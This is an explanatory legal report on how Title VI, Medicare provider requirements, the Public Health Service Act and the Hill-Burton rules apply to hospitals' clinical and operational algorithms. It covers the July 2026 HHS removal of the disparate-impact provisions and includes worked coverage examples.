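# Federal Civil Rights Enforcement of Hospital Algorithms: Title VI, Medicare and the Public Health Service Act

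## How hospital algorithms come under federal civil rights law

Hospitals in the United States use algorithms to decide which patients to offer extra nursing support, whom to treat first when ventilators run short, when a kidney patient can join a transplant list and which appointments to double-book. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure that turns facts about a patient into a score or a recommendation, whether it is a machine-learning model or a sum that a nurse can do on paper. Federal civil rights law applies to these algorithms because nearly every hospital takes federal money, chiefly through Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older, disabled and low-income people. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans race, color and national-origin discrimination in federally funded programs.

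For about sixty years, the Title VI regulations of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) prohibited both deliberate bias and neutral-looking methods that harmed one racial group more than others, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. HHS removed the disparate-impact provisions in a final rule effective July 24, 2026 (the 2026 Title VI rule). Its Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces Title VI against hospitals, now pursues only intentional discrimination under the statute.

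There are still legal reasons to measure effects. When HHS announced the rule, it said that OCR would consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when judging whether discrimination was intentional. A disparity can therefore still support a case, though it is no longer enough by itself. The decision-tool rule, a separate regulation under the Affordable Care Act, also remains in force and requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination in the tools they use for patient care.

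### What hospitals use algorithms for

Hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for extra care. For example, a hospital might run a program in which nurses phone people with several chronic illnesses, organize their medicines and book their appointments. It cannot afford a nurse for everybody, so it buys a score that predicts each patient's medical spending over the coming year and offers the program to the patients with the highest scores.

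Hospitals use triage scores to set priorities when resources are scarce. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24, with higher totals for sicker patients. Intensive care doctors devised it to describe how ill their patients were, but during the COVID-19 pandemic several states used it in emergency plans for deciding who should get a ventilator first.

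Clinical equations estimate things about the body that are hard to measure directly. Laboratories estimate how much blood the kidneys filter each minute from the patient's age, sex, and level of creatinine, a waste product. One widely used equation, published in 2009, also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A higher number means healthier kidneys, and an American transplant candidate who is not yet on dialysis generally starts to earn waiting time only at an estimate of 20 or below. A Black patient whose other values gave 18 received an estimate of about 20.9, and so had to get sicker before earning waiting time. Two kidney organizations recommended a version without race in 2021. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, reports that a growing number of specialties and hospitals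 have dropped tools that take race into account.

Some hospital algorithms handle logistics such as scheduling and bed management. A common one estimates the chance that a patient will miss an appointment. The clinic might then double-book the slot of anyone whose estimated chance is above 40 percent, and if both patients turn up, one has to wait. Patients who have missed visits before, perhaps because they depend on an unreliable bus, are the most likely to be double-booked. Similar models forecast discharges so that managers can predict which beds will come free.

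In 2024, 71 percent of the hospitals that answered an American Hospital Association survey used predictive AI inside their electronic health records, up from 66 percent a year earlier. Of the hospitals using it, about nine in ten predicted the course of inpatients' illness, 87 percent identified high-risk outpatients, 67 percent used predictions for scheduling, and 45 percent used them to recommend treatments. Predictive AI was in use at 86 percent of hospitals that belong to a larger system, compared with 37 percent of independent hospitals.

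Those figures come from only about half of the hospitals the association approached, and the person who answered was usually whoever knew most about the computer systems. The hospitals replied between April and September 2024, so use today is probably higher. The questions were about statistical and machine-learning models in the electronic record. Civil rights law equally covers the point scores and equations that staff work out by hand or that laboratories apply before a result reaches the doctor, and the survey would have missed many of these.

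### From score to decision

A score affects a patient only when someone attaches a consequence to it. In the nurse program, before anyone gets a phone call, the developer and the hospital have to decide what the algorithm predicts, what facts it uses, how high a score must be to prompt a call, and whether staff can depart from the result.

An algorithm's label is the quantity that developers train it to predict, such as next year's cost of care. The hospital wants to find the patients who would benefit most from a nurse, but its records do not include that information. Cost is a convenient substitute because it appears on every bill, but it understates need when people get less care than they need. Someone who cannot take time off work to see a doctor may be very ill and still have low medical costs. The problem is smaller for the kidney equation because researchers fitted it to laboratory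 measurements of filtration, which is what doctors want to know. SOFA has no such label because a panel of doctors agreed on the points.

The inputs are the facts about the patient used in the calculation: diagnoses, test results, past visits, prescriptions and sometimes race. Leaving race out does not necessarily remove its influence, because ZIP code, language and type of insurance all vary with race in American data, and a model can pick up much of the same pattern from them.

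Hospitals often set the threshold, the score that triggers an action, according to their budget. A hospital with 10,000 patients and enough nurses for 300 of them would set it to select the top 3 percent. If a grant pays for 200 more places, the threshold moves to the top 5 percent, and the racial makeup of the selected group may change even though the model is the same.

Human override lets a clinician depart from the score, for example by referring a patient who fell just short. Hospitals often present override as the safeguard, and it can be one, but it can also widen a gap if it mostly helps patients whose doctors have time to argue for them. Some systems leave little room for it. A scheduling program, for instance, may fill an appointment slot overnight, before any clerk has looked at the list.

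In the same 2024 survey, 74 percent of hospitals with predictive AI reported evaluating at least some of their models for bias, and 57 percent reported evaluating all or most of them. Another 21 percent did not know whether they had. The survey did not establish what those evaluations involved, and checking a model's accuracy for each racial group could easily miss harm that comes from the label or the threshold.

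### What Title VI forbids, and whom it binds

Section 601 of the Act prohibits discrimination on the ground of race, color or national origin in any program "receiving Federal financial assistance" (*Federally Assisted Programs*, 2022, 42 U.S.C. 2000d). No "person in the United States" may be excluded from such a program, denied its benefits or subjected to discrimination under it on those grounds. The section does not cover sex, age or disability, which other statutes address.

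Title VI binds recipients, the organizations that receive the federal assistance. A hospital is normally a recipient. The software company that sold it a risk score may well not be, but buying the score from outside does not excuse the hospital. The HHS regulation, as eCFR's *Discrimination prohibited* reproduced it in June 2026, bars a recipient from discriminating "directly or through contractual or other arrangements." This matters because 80 percent of the hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from the company that supplied their electronic records. The acts the regulation forbids on the ground of race, color or national origin include denying someone a service, providing it in a different manner, and treating someone differently in deciding whether they meet an eligibility requirement. None of these prohibitions depends on the effects language that HHS removed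 in July, and OCR can still enforce them.

HHS's *Discrimination on the Basis of Race, Color, or National Origin (including LEP)* describes Title VI as protecting people of every race, color or national origin. A hospital could therefore face a complaint if it found that its risk score was passing over Black patients and responded by giving them a lower cut-off, because it would be sorting patients by race.

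Title VI does not define "discrimination." Rosenbaum (2026) traces two meanings to the regulations that the Johnson administration issued soon after the Civil Rights Act passed. Intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of race, color or national origin. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intent behind it.

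Suppose the hospital with the nurse program has 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients who are equally ill. If managers admit white patients at a score of 90 but Black patients only at 95, they are discriminating intentionally, even if the difference excludes only one person. Now suppose the cut-off is 90 for everybody, race is not an input, and the algorithm is trained to predict next year's cost. Because doctors and hospitals have spent less on the Black patients for the same illnesses, those patients get lower scores, and the hospital enrolls 60 of the white patients and 35 of the Black patients. This unintended difference in enrollment is a disparate impact.

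Until July 24, 2026, OCR could pursue the hospital with the single cut-off because of the effect, and the hospital might then have had to justify its score. OCR now has to find intent. The 60 and the 35 would count as evidence, but OCR would also need other evidence, such as messages in which managers discussed the gap and kept the score because they preferred the result. The Department of Justice (2025) took the same position when it changed its own regulations. The National Law Review pointed out that the department's rule did not rule out using data on disparate outcomes to help prove discrimination.

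Rosenbaum thinks the government has misread Title VI, which bans "discrimination" without saying that it must be intentional. The Department of Justice relies on the Supreme Court's statement that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, which is hard to argue against. The more open question was always whether agencies could go further by regulation, and HHS has now answered it for hospitals by withdrawing its own regulations that did so.

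### Who enforces it

OCR is the office a patient or hospital is most likely to deal with. It takes complaints, opens reviews on its own initiative, negotiates settlements and can begin enforcement action. Besides civil rights law, it enforces medical privacy law and the statutes that protect religious and moral objections in health care. In May HHS (2026) reorganized it into three divisions along those lines, with an Enforcement Division to process complaints for all of them. One aim in the announcement was to address race discrimination "in a color-blind manner." On September 8 HHS (2026) announced that OCR had found violations of Title VI and of Section 1557, the nondiscrimination section of the Affordable Care Act, in admissions at Duke's medical school. The case gives some idea of what that aim means, but because it concerned the selection of students, it is weak evidence of how OCR would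 handle a patient risk score.

Under a 1980 executive order, the Attorney General oversees how all federal agencies carry out Title VI and must approve their Title VI regulations. The Department of Justice has its own Title VI regulations for the organizations it funds, so its December 2025 rule did not by itself change the HHS regulations that apply to hospitals. The Department can also go to court, including when HHS refers a hospital to it.

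The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid with the states, pays hospitals and sets the health and safety conditions they must meet to be paid. CMS is not the main civil rights enforcer, but it has a role in Section 1557. It issued HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) jointly with OCR, and the rule amended CMS's regulations for Medicaid and children's health insurance as well as the civil rights regulations.

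### Key dates

- **July 1964.** Congress passes the Civil Rights Act. In December the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the predecessor of HHS, issues the first Title VI regulations, which include a ban on methods with a discriminatory "effect."
- **2001.** In *Alexander v. Sandoval* the Supreme Court holds that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations. Federal agencies still can.
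- **2010.** Congress passes the Affordable Care Act. Its Section 1557 bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age and disability in federally funded health programs.
- **May 2024.** HHS publishes the Section 1557 rule that contains the decision-tool rule. According to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI*, the tools in question include those for risk prediction and diagnosis and also those for hospital operations and the allocation of resources. A federal court vacated some gender-identity provisions in October 2025, and HHS (2026) has confirmed that the rest remains in force.
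- **April 2025.** President Trump signs Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directs the Attorney General to start repealing or amending the Title VI regulations of all agencies.
- **December 2025.** The Department of Justice removes disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations.
- **July 2026.** HHS does the same, without first inviting public comment. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, from an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI.

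## Checking that a hospital and its algorithm are covered

HHS removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI rules in July 2026 but kept the provisions on who is covered. An assessor therefore still starts by asking whether the hospital receives a kind of federal money that triggers coverage, how much of the hospital is then covered, and whether it matters that someone else built the algorithm. This takes a few minutes for most hospitals. It takes longer for a doctors' practice with little federal income, or for a hospital that has lost track of construction agreements it signed in the 1960s.

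### Does the hospital receive federal financial assistance?

Federal financial assistance is money, property or help that the government provides to support an activity. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination Under Programs Receiving Federal Assistance*, a copy of the HHS Title VI regulation as it stood on June 10, 2026, lists grants, loans, donated property, loaned federal staff, federal land or buildings sold or leased at a reduced price, and any federal contract that has assistance among its purposes. An ordinary purchase does not count, such as when the Army pays a hospital the going rate to examine recruits.

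A hospital can receive federal assistance directly or through another recipient. Medicare Part A, which covers hospital stays, pays hospitals directly. Medicaid money reaches hospitals through the states, and those hospitals are recipients too. The patients whom the money helps are not recipients. An appendix to the regulation names Part A, Medicaid and several dozen kinds of grant under the Public Health Service Act, the main federal statute on public health. These include grants for medical research, immunization, nurse training and emergency rooms. The list is not exhaustive, and a single research grant can make a hospital a recipient.

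Title VI does not cover a veterans' hospital, because the federal government runs the hospital itself and there is no recipient of federal funds. HHS explained in its 2024 rule that Congress applied Section 1557 to programs that federal agencies administer themselves as well as to those they fund.

Hospitals used to dispute that Medicare and Medicaid payments were federal assistance. The leading decision is *United States v. Baylor University Medical Center* (1984), from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In 1980 HHS received a complaint that Baylor had refused to let a deaf patient bring an interpreter, at no cost to the hospital, to her discussions with medical staff before and after surgery. Baylor would not let HHS investigate, arguing that it received no federal assistance, although its inpatient and emergency services had taken in more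 than $29 million from Medicare Part A in a single year.

The case arose under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination in federally funded programs. Congress had modeled that section on Title VI, so the judges looked to the history of Title VI. When Congress created Medicare and Medicaid in 1965, several senators said that hospitals taking the money would have to obey Title VI, and no senator disagreed. Medicaid had also grown out of an older program of aid to the states that members of Congress had named in 1964 as one Title VI would cover. The judges also gave weight to HHS regulations that had long listed both programs as covered.

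Baylor also argued that Medicare is health insurance and that Title VI does not apply to assistance in the form of a federal "contract of insurance or guaranty." The judges took this argument more seriously. They answered that Congress wrote the exception with federally insured bank deposits and guaranteed mortgages in mind, because it did not want Title VI to become a national fair-housing law. Those are voluntary agreements that individuals pay for, whereas Medicare Part A is compulsory and financed by payroll taxes. Five of the six earlier cases that had squarely considered whether Medicare and Medicaid counted as federal financial assistance had held that they did.

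### Medicare Part B

Part B pays for doctors' services and outpatient care. For almost sixty years, HHS and its predecessor did not treat it as federal financial assistance, partly because they saw it as money for the patient, who in the early days had often paid the doctor and then claimed the cost back. The exclusion rarely mattered to hospitals, which nearly always had Part A income, but it did matter to doctors in private practice. A group of heart specialists whose only federal income came from Part B could use a biased score to choose patients for follow-up without being subject to Title VI.

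HHS reversed its position in the 2024 Section 1557 rule, which gave notice that Part B meets the definition of federal financial assistance. That is still the position. The October 2025 court ruling against the rule concerned only gender identity, as HHS (2026) confirmed, and the June copy of the Title VI regulation has Part B as entry 155 in the appendix. (The entries for Part A and Part B both carry the name "supplementary medical insurance," which properly belongs to Part B, so anyone looking them up should go by the statutory citation.)

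The provisions that LeadingAge listed as removed by the 2026 Title VI rule concern discriminatory effects and race-conscious remedies, not who is covered. On August 21, CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination Under Programs Receiving Federal Assistance*, a private copy of the regulation's table of contents, still listed the sections on assurances and definitions and the appendix of covered programs. A table of contents would not show changes in wording within a section, but HHS's *OCR Dear Colleague Letter on Civil Rights Protections Against Antisemitic Discrimination* (2026) is further evidence that HHS has not narrowed coverage. The letter, dated September 3, reminded all recipients of HHS money of their duties under Title VI and Section 1557.

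A court might be less willing to accept HHS's view of Part B than of Part A. Enrollment in Part B is voluntary and enrollees pay a premium, so it looks more like the insurance that the Fifth Circuit thought Congress meant to exempt. The Fifth Circuit also deferred to the department's longstanding reading of the law, but since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still respect a view that an agency has held consistently from the start, which HHS can claim for Part A but not for Part B.

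Congress expressly included "contracts of insurance" among the kinds of assistance that trigger Section 1557, so a practice that won the insurance argument under Title VI would probably still be bound by Section 1557 and therefore by the decision-tool rule.

### Does coverage reach the whole hospital?

Title VI applies to a "program or activity" that receives federal assistance, and in the 1980s courts read those words narrowly. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), a sex discrimination case under a statute with the same wording, the Supreme Court held that federal student grants brought only the college's financial aid program under the law. A few months later the Fifth Circuit, bound by that ruling, held in the Baylor case that HHS could investigate the inpatient and emergency services because Medicare and Medicaid paid for them. Under that reading, a hospital could have argued that the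 law did not cover its scheduling software if the clinic using it took only private insurance.

Congress rejected this reading in the Civil Rights Restoration Act of 1987, which became law in March 1988 over President Reagan's veto. The Act defined "program or activity" as all of an organization's operations, provided that any part of it receives federal assistance. How far that extends depends on the kind of organization:

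- For a private company whose main business is health care, it means the entire company. Most private hospitals fall here.
- For a public hospital, it means the whole government department or agency that receives the money.
- For a university, it means the whole university, including a hospital that the university itself operates.
- For a company in some other line of business, such as a supermarket chain with a clinic in one store, it means only the site that receives the money, unless the assistance went to the company as a whole.

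The definition is still in force, and the 2026 Title VI rule does not restore the older approach. A hospital that bills Medicare for inpatients is therefore covered when it forecasts discharges, double-books a clinic or decides which unpaid bills to send to collectors, even though Medicare does not pay for that work.

The protection also covers all patients. The deaf patient whose treatment led to the Baylor case was not a Medicare or Medicaid beneficiary, and the court held that HHS could investigate anyway. It quoted a 1983 House committee report saying that hospitals that take federal money must serve "all patients" without discrimination. A 35-year-old with insurance through work has the same protection from a discriminatory score as a 70-year-old on Medicare.

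Coverage is harder to establish in large health systems, where one parent company may own six hospitals, a doctors' group and a data business, each separately incorporated. The Act covers "an entire corporation," which does not settle whether a parent and its subsidiary count as one. If the parent chose the algorithm but receives no federal money itself, it might argue that it is not a recipient. A complainant can usually avoid that argument by naming the hospital that used the algorithm, since the hospital will almost certainly be a recipient.

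Title VI largely excludes employment. If a hospital uses software to screen nurses' job applications, a rejected applicant would normally turn to employment discrimination law instead. The exceptions are narrow and mainly concern federal programs meant to provide jobs.

### Does coverage reach an algorithm bought from a vendor?

A hospital is responsible for a score it buys, because Title VI also bans discrimination through contracts. If a vendor's formula takes points off for patients born abroad and the hospital uses it to choose patients for the nurse program, OCR would investigate the hospital. An indemnity clause may let the hospital recover its costs from the vendor, but the hospital cannot transfer its duty under Title VI.

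In an example in its regulation, HHS also applies the ban to services that a grantee buys from hospitals, nursing homes and similar institutions for the people in its program. The example most closely fits a hospital that pays another company to run the whole nurse program. Buying only the software is a little further from the example, but the ban's general wording is broad enough to cover it.

A hospital responsible for a score has to answer OCR's questions about it, but that responsibility does not make it guilty of discrimination. Since July, OCR has had to find intent to discriminate, so a hospital that did not know what was in the vendor's formula has a better defense than one that knew and kept using it.

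The vendor is usually outside Title VI. Some of the money the hospital pays it may originally have come from Medicare, but the hospital is paying for a product. The Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Department of Transportation v. Paralyzed Veterans of America* (1986), a Section 504 case. Airlines benefited from federal grants to airports, but the Court held that this did not bring the airlines under Section 504, because the airports had received the grants.

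A vendor can itself be a recipient of federal funds. If a university medical center builds a risk score for its own patients and licenses it to others, all of the university's operations are covered. Coverage is less clear for a software company that wins a federal research grant to develop its score, because a company that sells tools to doctors is arguably not in the business of providing health care. If it is not, and the grant is for one project, only the site that receives the money would be covered. By contrast, a telehealth company that treats patients and bills Medicaid is a health care provider, so the whole company is covered.

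Vendors often treat their formulas as trade secrets, but under the June text of the regulation, a recipient must give HHS access to the records the agency needs to judge compliance and cannot refuse on grounds of confidentiality. If another company alone holds the information and will not hand it over, the hospital must certify this and describe its efforts to get it. A hospital has more bargaining power before signing a contract than during an investigation. Before signing, it should at least find out what the label is, which inputs the formula uses, and how the score performed for each racial group in the vendor's tests, and obtain a contractual right to share all of this with OCR.

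### What Medicare adds

A hospital cannot bill Part A without a provider agreement. A September 2026 copy of the Medicare regulations in Lexaris, a legal database, defines this as an agreement between CMS and the provider to serve Medicare beneficiaries and comply with section 1866 of the Social Security Act. 42 CFR 489.10 requires providers to meet civil rights requirements to take part in Medicare, and its July 2026 text in eCFR lists Title VI first among the laws they must satisfy. Under 42 CFR 489.12, CMS will not enter into an agreement with a provider that fails to meet the civil rights requirements.

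According to HHS's *Civil Rights Clearance for Medicare Provider Applicants*, a provider that is joining Medicare Part A or changing owners needs clearance from OCR and must sign an attestation that it complies with the civil rights laws OCR enforces. A hospital that joined Medicare decades ago and has never been sold may not have had such a review for a long time. A sale is therefore one of the few times OCR reviews a hospital without having received a complaint.

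The Title VI regulation also requires recipients to give an assurance, a written promise to comply that must let the United States seek its enforcement in court. In the Baylor litigation, the trial court held that the government could sue to enforce the hospital's assurance as a contract. For most kinds of assistance, the assurance applies for as long as the recipient receives the money. It covers the treatment of patients throughout the institution, so a hospital cannot limit it to the departments that Medicare pays for.

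Medicare has no discrimination test of its own. It requires providers to meet the "applicable" requirements of Title VI, so the most natural reading is that a provider's Medicare obligations change when the Title VI regulation changes. Before July 24, 2026, a hospital that used a neutral score with an unjustified racial effect risked breaching both the Title VI regulation and its Medicare obligations. Now the Medicare requirement appears to include only the ban on intentional discrimination. OCR can enforce that ban, CMS can refuse a provider agreement over it, and the Department of Justice can sue on the provider's assurance of compliance.

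### What the Public Health Service Act adds

The Public Health Service Act gives states several block grants, which are lump sums for broad purposes such as preventive care, mental health and addiction treatment. A hospital may get some of this money from its state to run a clinic. Under the programs' nondiscrimination sections, 42 U.S.C. 300w-7 for preventive health and 300x-57 for mental health and addiction, anything the grants pay for counts as receiving federal financial assistance under Title VI and the parallel laws on age, disability and sex. The sections also ban religious discrimination. If HHS finds a violation, it first asks the state's governor to secure compliance, and the governor has up to 60 days. HHS can then use its ordinary Title VI powers or refer the case to the Attorney General. For race, these sections confirm that Title VI applies and give the governor a role in enforcement,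 but they do not restore disparate-impact liability.

Hill-Burton is different because HHS has not repealed the program's rule about effects. The federal program paid to build and modernize about 6,800 hospitals and other health facilities from the late 1940s to the 1990s. Congress placed it in Title VI of the Public Health Service Act, which is unrelated to Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The original Hill-Burton law allowed separate hospitals for Black and white patients until a federal appeals court struck that provision down in 1963.

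Facilities that took the money made two promises, according to an old HHS leaflet. The first was to provide a reasonable amount of care to people who could not pay, a duty that generally lasted 20 years and that few facilities still have. The second, the community service assurance, was to serve everyone living in the area.

The community service promise does not expire. OCR's page *Medical Treatment in Hill-Burton Funded Healthcare Facilities* applies it to every facility that "ever gave" the assurance under the program. HHS lists the facilities that still owe free care, but a hospital missing from that list may still owe community service. The original grant file is better evidence, and the hospital, the state health department or HHS may have it.

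42 CFR 124.603 spells out the promise. It was intact in eCFR's *Community Service* as of August 10, 2026, seventeen days after HHS changed its Title VI rules. A facility must make the services in the federally funded part of its building available to everyone living in its service area. It may not discriminate on the basis of race, color, national origin, creed or any other ground unrelated to the person's need for the service or the service's availability there. It may turn away people who cannot pay, unless they need emergency care or it still owes them free care.

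Paragraph (d) bans admission policies that have the *effect* of excluding people on a forbidden ground. HHS gave three examples when it wrote the rule in 1979:

- A hospital admits only patients whom its own staff doctors refer, which shuts out people who have no such doctor.
- A hospital accepts Medicaid, but hardly any of its doctors will treat Medicaid patients.
- A hospital demands a deposit in advance, which shuts out people who could pay the bill in installments.

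The hospital does not have to intend the exclusion in any of these examples. A complainant also does not have to compare racial groups, because the rule forbids exclusion on any ground unrelated to the patient's need for a service or the service's availability. That makes the rule broader than the old disparate-impact test, which required a difference by race, color or national origin. HHS let hospitals keep the policies in its examples but required them to offer another way to be admitted, such as a rota of doctors willing to take patients without one.

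The rule is narrower in other ways. It protects only people who live in the service area, including those who moved there for work. Paragraph (d) concerns admission, which might not include a program of phone calls to patients at home. A hospital could also defend a scoring system by arguing that its places were limited, since availability is a permitted ground. The best reply is that a shortage explains why some people must miss out, but not why these particular people were left out. All three of HHS's examples predate modern algorithms, so anyone using the rule against a risk score would be testing a new argument. HHS could also amend the rule, as it has amended its Title VI regulations.

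For now, HHS, the Attorney General and people who file complaints can all enforce it. HHS can investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint, and a facility has to file a compliance report every three fiscal years. If a facility has unlawfully restricted its services, HHS can require it to adopt a plan to open them up, or ask the Attorney General to sue to make the facility keep its promise. The person who complained can also sue if HHS dismisses the complaint or if the Attorney General hasn't sued within six months. HHS may dismiss a complaint without deciding it, but only after at least 45 days.

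### A worked example

A hypothetical private nonprofit hospital earns $80 million a year from Medicare Part A and received a Hill-Burton grant in 1967 to build a wing. It licenses a risk score from a software company that has no federal grants, and offers a nurse program to the 300 of its 10,000 patients with the highest scores. One patient not offered the program is a 45-year-old woman with private insurance who lives nearby.

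Medicare Part A payments make the hospital a recipient of federal funds. Because its main business is health care, Title VI covers all of its operations and protects the woman even though Medicare has never paid for her care. The hospital, not the software company, is responsible for the score. If she complains, OCR can investigate under Title VI whether the hospital intentionally discriminated. The same federal money also makes the hospital subject to Section 1557 and the decision-tool rule.

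If the hospital gave up Medicare, Medicaid and every other current source of federal money, the 1967 grant would still bind it to Title VI, because the assurance that comes with a construction grant lasts as long as the building serves its original purpose or a similar one. A grant paid out in 1962 would not, because the Title VI regulation does not cover money paid before it took effect in early 1965. The Hill-Burton community service promise would bind the hospital under either grant.

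That promise probably does not help the woman with the nurse program. It covers services in the wing that the grant paid for, and the nurses work by phone from an office that the hospital built with its own money in 1998.

Then the hospital starts using the same score to fill 20 monitored beds in the 1967 wing. One day, doctors judge that 30 patients need a monitored bed about equally. The score ranks them by predicted cost, and 10 patients go without. Seven of those 10 have no regular doctor, so they have run up few medical bills and their predicted costs are low.

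This is now an admission policy in a building that Hill-Burton paid for, and it resembles HHS's example of patients shut out because they have no doctor on the hospital's staff. The hospital can argue that predicted cost is a reasonable measure of need and that it had only 20 beds. The patients can point to the doctors' judgment that all 30 had about the same need. The hospital might be able to fix the problem and keep the score, for instance by having a doctor review any patient with a short billing history before beds are assigned. If it does nothing, any of the seven who lives in the service area can complain to HHS, whatever their race, and may later be able to sue the hospital.

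## Choosing the legal test after the July 2026 rule change

The only Title VI test for a hospital's algorithm is now whether the hospital meant to discriminate. But a hospital can violate the Hill-Burton admission rule or HHS's disability rules through effects alone, and it can violate the decision-tool rule simply by not checking its tools. None of these rules is as broad as the Title VI test that HHS dropped.

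### The provision that HHS dropped

The old test was in 45 CFR 80.3(b)(2), which governed how a recipient decided what services to offer, who could have them and in what situations. Hospital algorithms make or shape those decisions. Under the June 2026 text in eCFR, a recipient could not use "criteria or methods of administration" that had the effect of discriminating by race, color or national origin, or criteria that had the effect of defeating or substantially impairing a program's objectives for people of a particular race.

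In the nurse program, predicted cost and the cut-off are criteria, and ranking patients from their billing records is a method. The clause about objectives fits even more closely, because if the program exists to help the sickest patients and the score misses many of the sickest Black patients, the program fails in its purpose for them.

OCR did not have to prove that the hospital intended to discriminate, but a disparity alone did not establish a violation. Once OCR had shown a substantial disparity, the hospital could defend the score as necessary for a legitimate aim. OCR could then answer that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that aim comparably well.

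The Supreme Court relied on this provision in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), when it ruled for about 1,800 Chinese-speaking students who had received no help with English from San Francisco's public schools. In *Bakke* (1978), a case on medical school admissions, five Justices concluded that the statute itself forbids only what the Constitution would forbid a government to do, which means intentional discrimination. In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1983), five Justices nevertheless thought that agencies could go further by regulation, though they did not agree on a single opinion. The regulation therefore forbade more than the statute did, and the Court had never squarely held that this was allowed.

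### What *Sandoval* decided

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the Justice Department's version of the effects provision. Martha Sandoval had sued on behalf of people who could not take Alabama's driver's license exam in English, the only language the state offered. The state agency received federal grants, and the lower courts found that its policy had a discriminatory effect by national origin, in breach of the provision. The Supreme Court did not review that finding.

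Justice Scalia's majority opinion relied on the difference between two sections of Title VI. Section 601 bans only intentional discrimination, and individuals can sue to enforce it. Section 602 directs federal agencies to "effectuate" that ban by issuing rules. The effects regulation prohibited conduct that section 601 permits, so a private suit over effects would have to rest on section 602. That section is addressed to agencies and gives them their own ways to enforce their rules. If an agency has tried and failed to get a recipient to comply voluntarily, it can cut off funds after a hearing or use other lawful means, such as a referral to the Justice Department. The majority found no sign that Congress had also meant to allow private suits under section 602.

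The majority assumed, without deciding, that the regulation was valid, but said it was in "considerable tension" with the Court's earlier cases. Opponents of disparate impact have quoted that phrase ever since.

Before 2001, patients and civil rights groups could sue hospitals over discriminatory effects. In the 1970s they tried to stop a medical center in Wilmington, Delaware, from moving most of its beds to the suburbs. The hospital won, but in 1981 the Third Circuit accepted that such effects could be enough to start a Title VI case. After *Sandoval*, a patient with the same kind of claim could only complain to OCR, which might not act.

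The agencies made little use of the power the Court had left them. The Department of Justice describes its enforcement of the effects provisions since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic." It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews of its grant recipients in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and it did not track how many concerned effects alone. For comparison, it made about 5,900 awards in fiscal year 2023.

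### From the executive order to the HHS rule

In Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, President Trump began the repeal of the Title VI effects rules and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation so far as it imposes disparate-impact liability. He also told them to re-evaluate their ongoing cases, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn's summary, *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*. Title VI rules need the president's approval, and the order revoked the approvals that earlier presidents had given the Justice Department's effects provisions in 1966 and 1973.

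The Justice Department amended its regulations on December 10, 2025. It deleted its general effects provision, its provisions on affirmative action, and a provision on employment practices that tend to cause discrimination against the people a program serves. It also cut the words "or effect" from its rule on choosing sites for facilities. It kept a provision telling recipients to have data available on the race of the people they serve, because the data can help prove intent. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025) explain in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, written for clients of the law firm Jenner & Block, that the department will no longer investigate disparate-impact claims under Title VI.

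HHS announced its own rule on July 23, 2026, and it took effect the next day. The Department of Education (2026) published a matching rule on July 24 (91 FR 46733), so a university medical center that also receives education grants does not face an effects test under that department's rules either.

HHS aimed at provisions that "impose or exemplify" disparate-impact liability, as Brossi and Crossan (2026) report in *Holland & Knight Health Dose*, a law firm's newsletter. LeadingAge names three that HHS removed:

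- **The effects provision**, 80.3(b)(2).
- **The duty to remedy past discrimination.** A recipient that had discriminated by race, color or national origin had to take affirmative action to overcome the effects.
- **Special consideration of race.** A recipient could consider race, color or national origin in order to make its benefits more widely available to groups it was not serving adequately. HHS had put this permission among the worked examples in 80.5.

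LeadingAge's list covers only some of the removals. The site provision, 80.3(b)(3), very probably went or changed as well. It forbade a recipient to choose a location "with the effect of excluding individuals" because of race (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). The Justice Department could drop the word "effect" from its version and still have a ban on purposeful exclusion. HHS's version did not mention purpose in that clause, so HHS would have had to rewrite or delete it. HHS also had counterparts to the Justice Department's other deleted provisions, on employment and voluntary affirmative action, and the logic of HHS's rule applies to them too. The old text is still widely available online, so an assessor who needs the exact wording should use a version dated after July 24, 2026.

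On the same day, HHS separately rescinded Appendix B to its Title VI rules, a set of 1979 guidelines on vocational education. HHS had not used the guidelines since 1980, and rescinding them does not affect hospital algorithms.

The loss of the remedial duty could matter to hospitals that once used race in a formula. In 2023 the national transplant network had kidney programs review their waiting lists and credit Black patients with the time they had lost because of the old kidney equation. The Title VI rules no longer require a recipient to correct its own past discrimination in this way. A hospital may still do so, but it must be ready to defend the use of race. Correcting an identified error patient by patient is much easier to defend than reserving a share of places in the nurse program for Black patients. The permission for special consideration never clearly allowed such reservations,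 and the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard's admissions policy made them even riskier.

### The arguments over the repeal

HHS's best argument is that if Title VI bans only intentional discrimination, a rule against unintentional effects looks like a law that Congress never passed. The Justice Department adds that under *Loper Bright*, the 2024 case on agency interpretation, a statute has one best meaning, which an agency cannot broaden.

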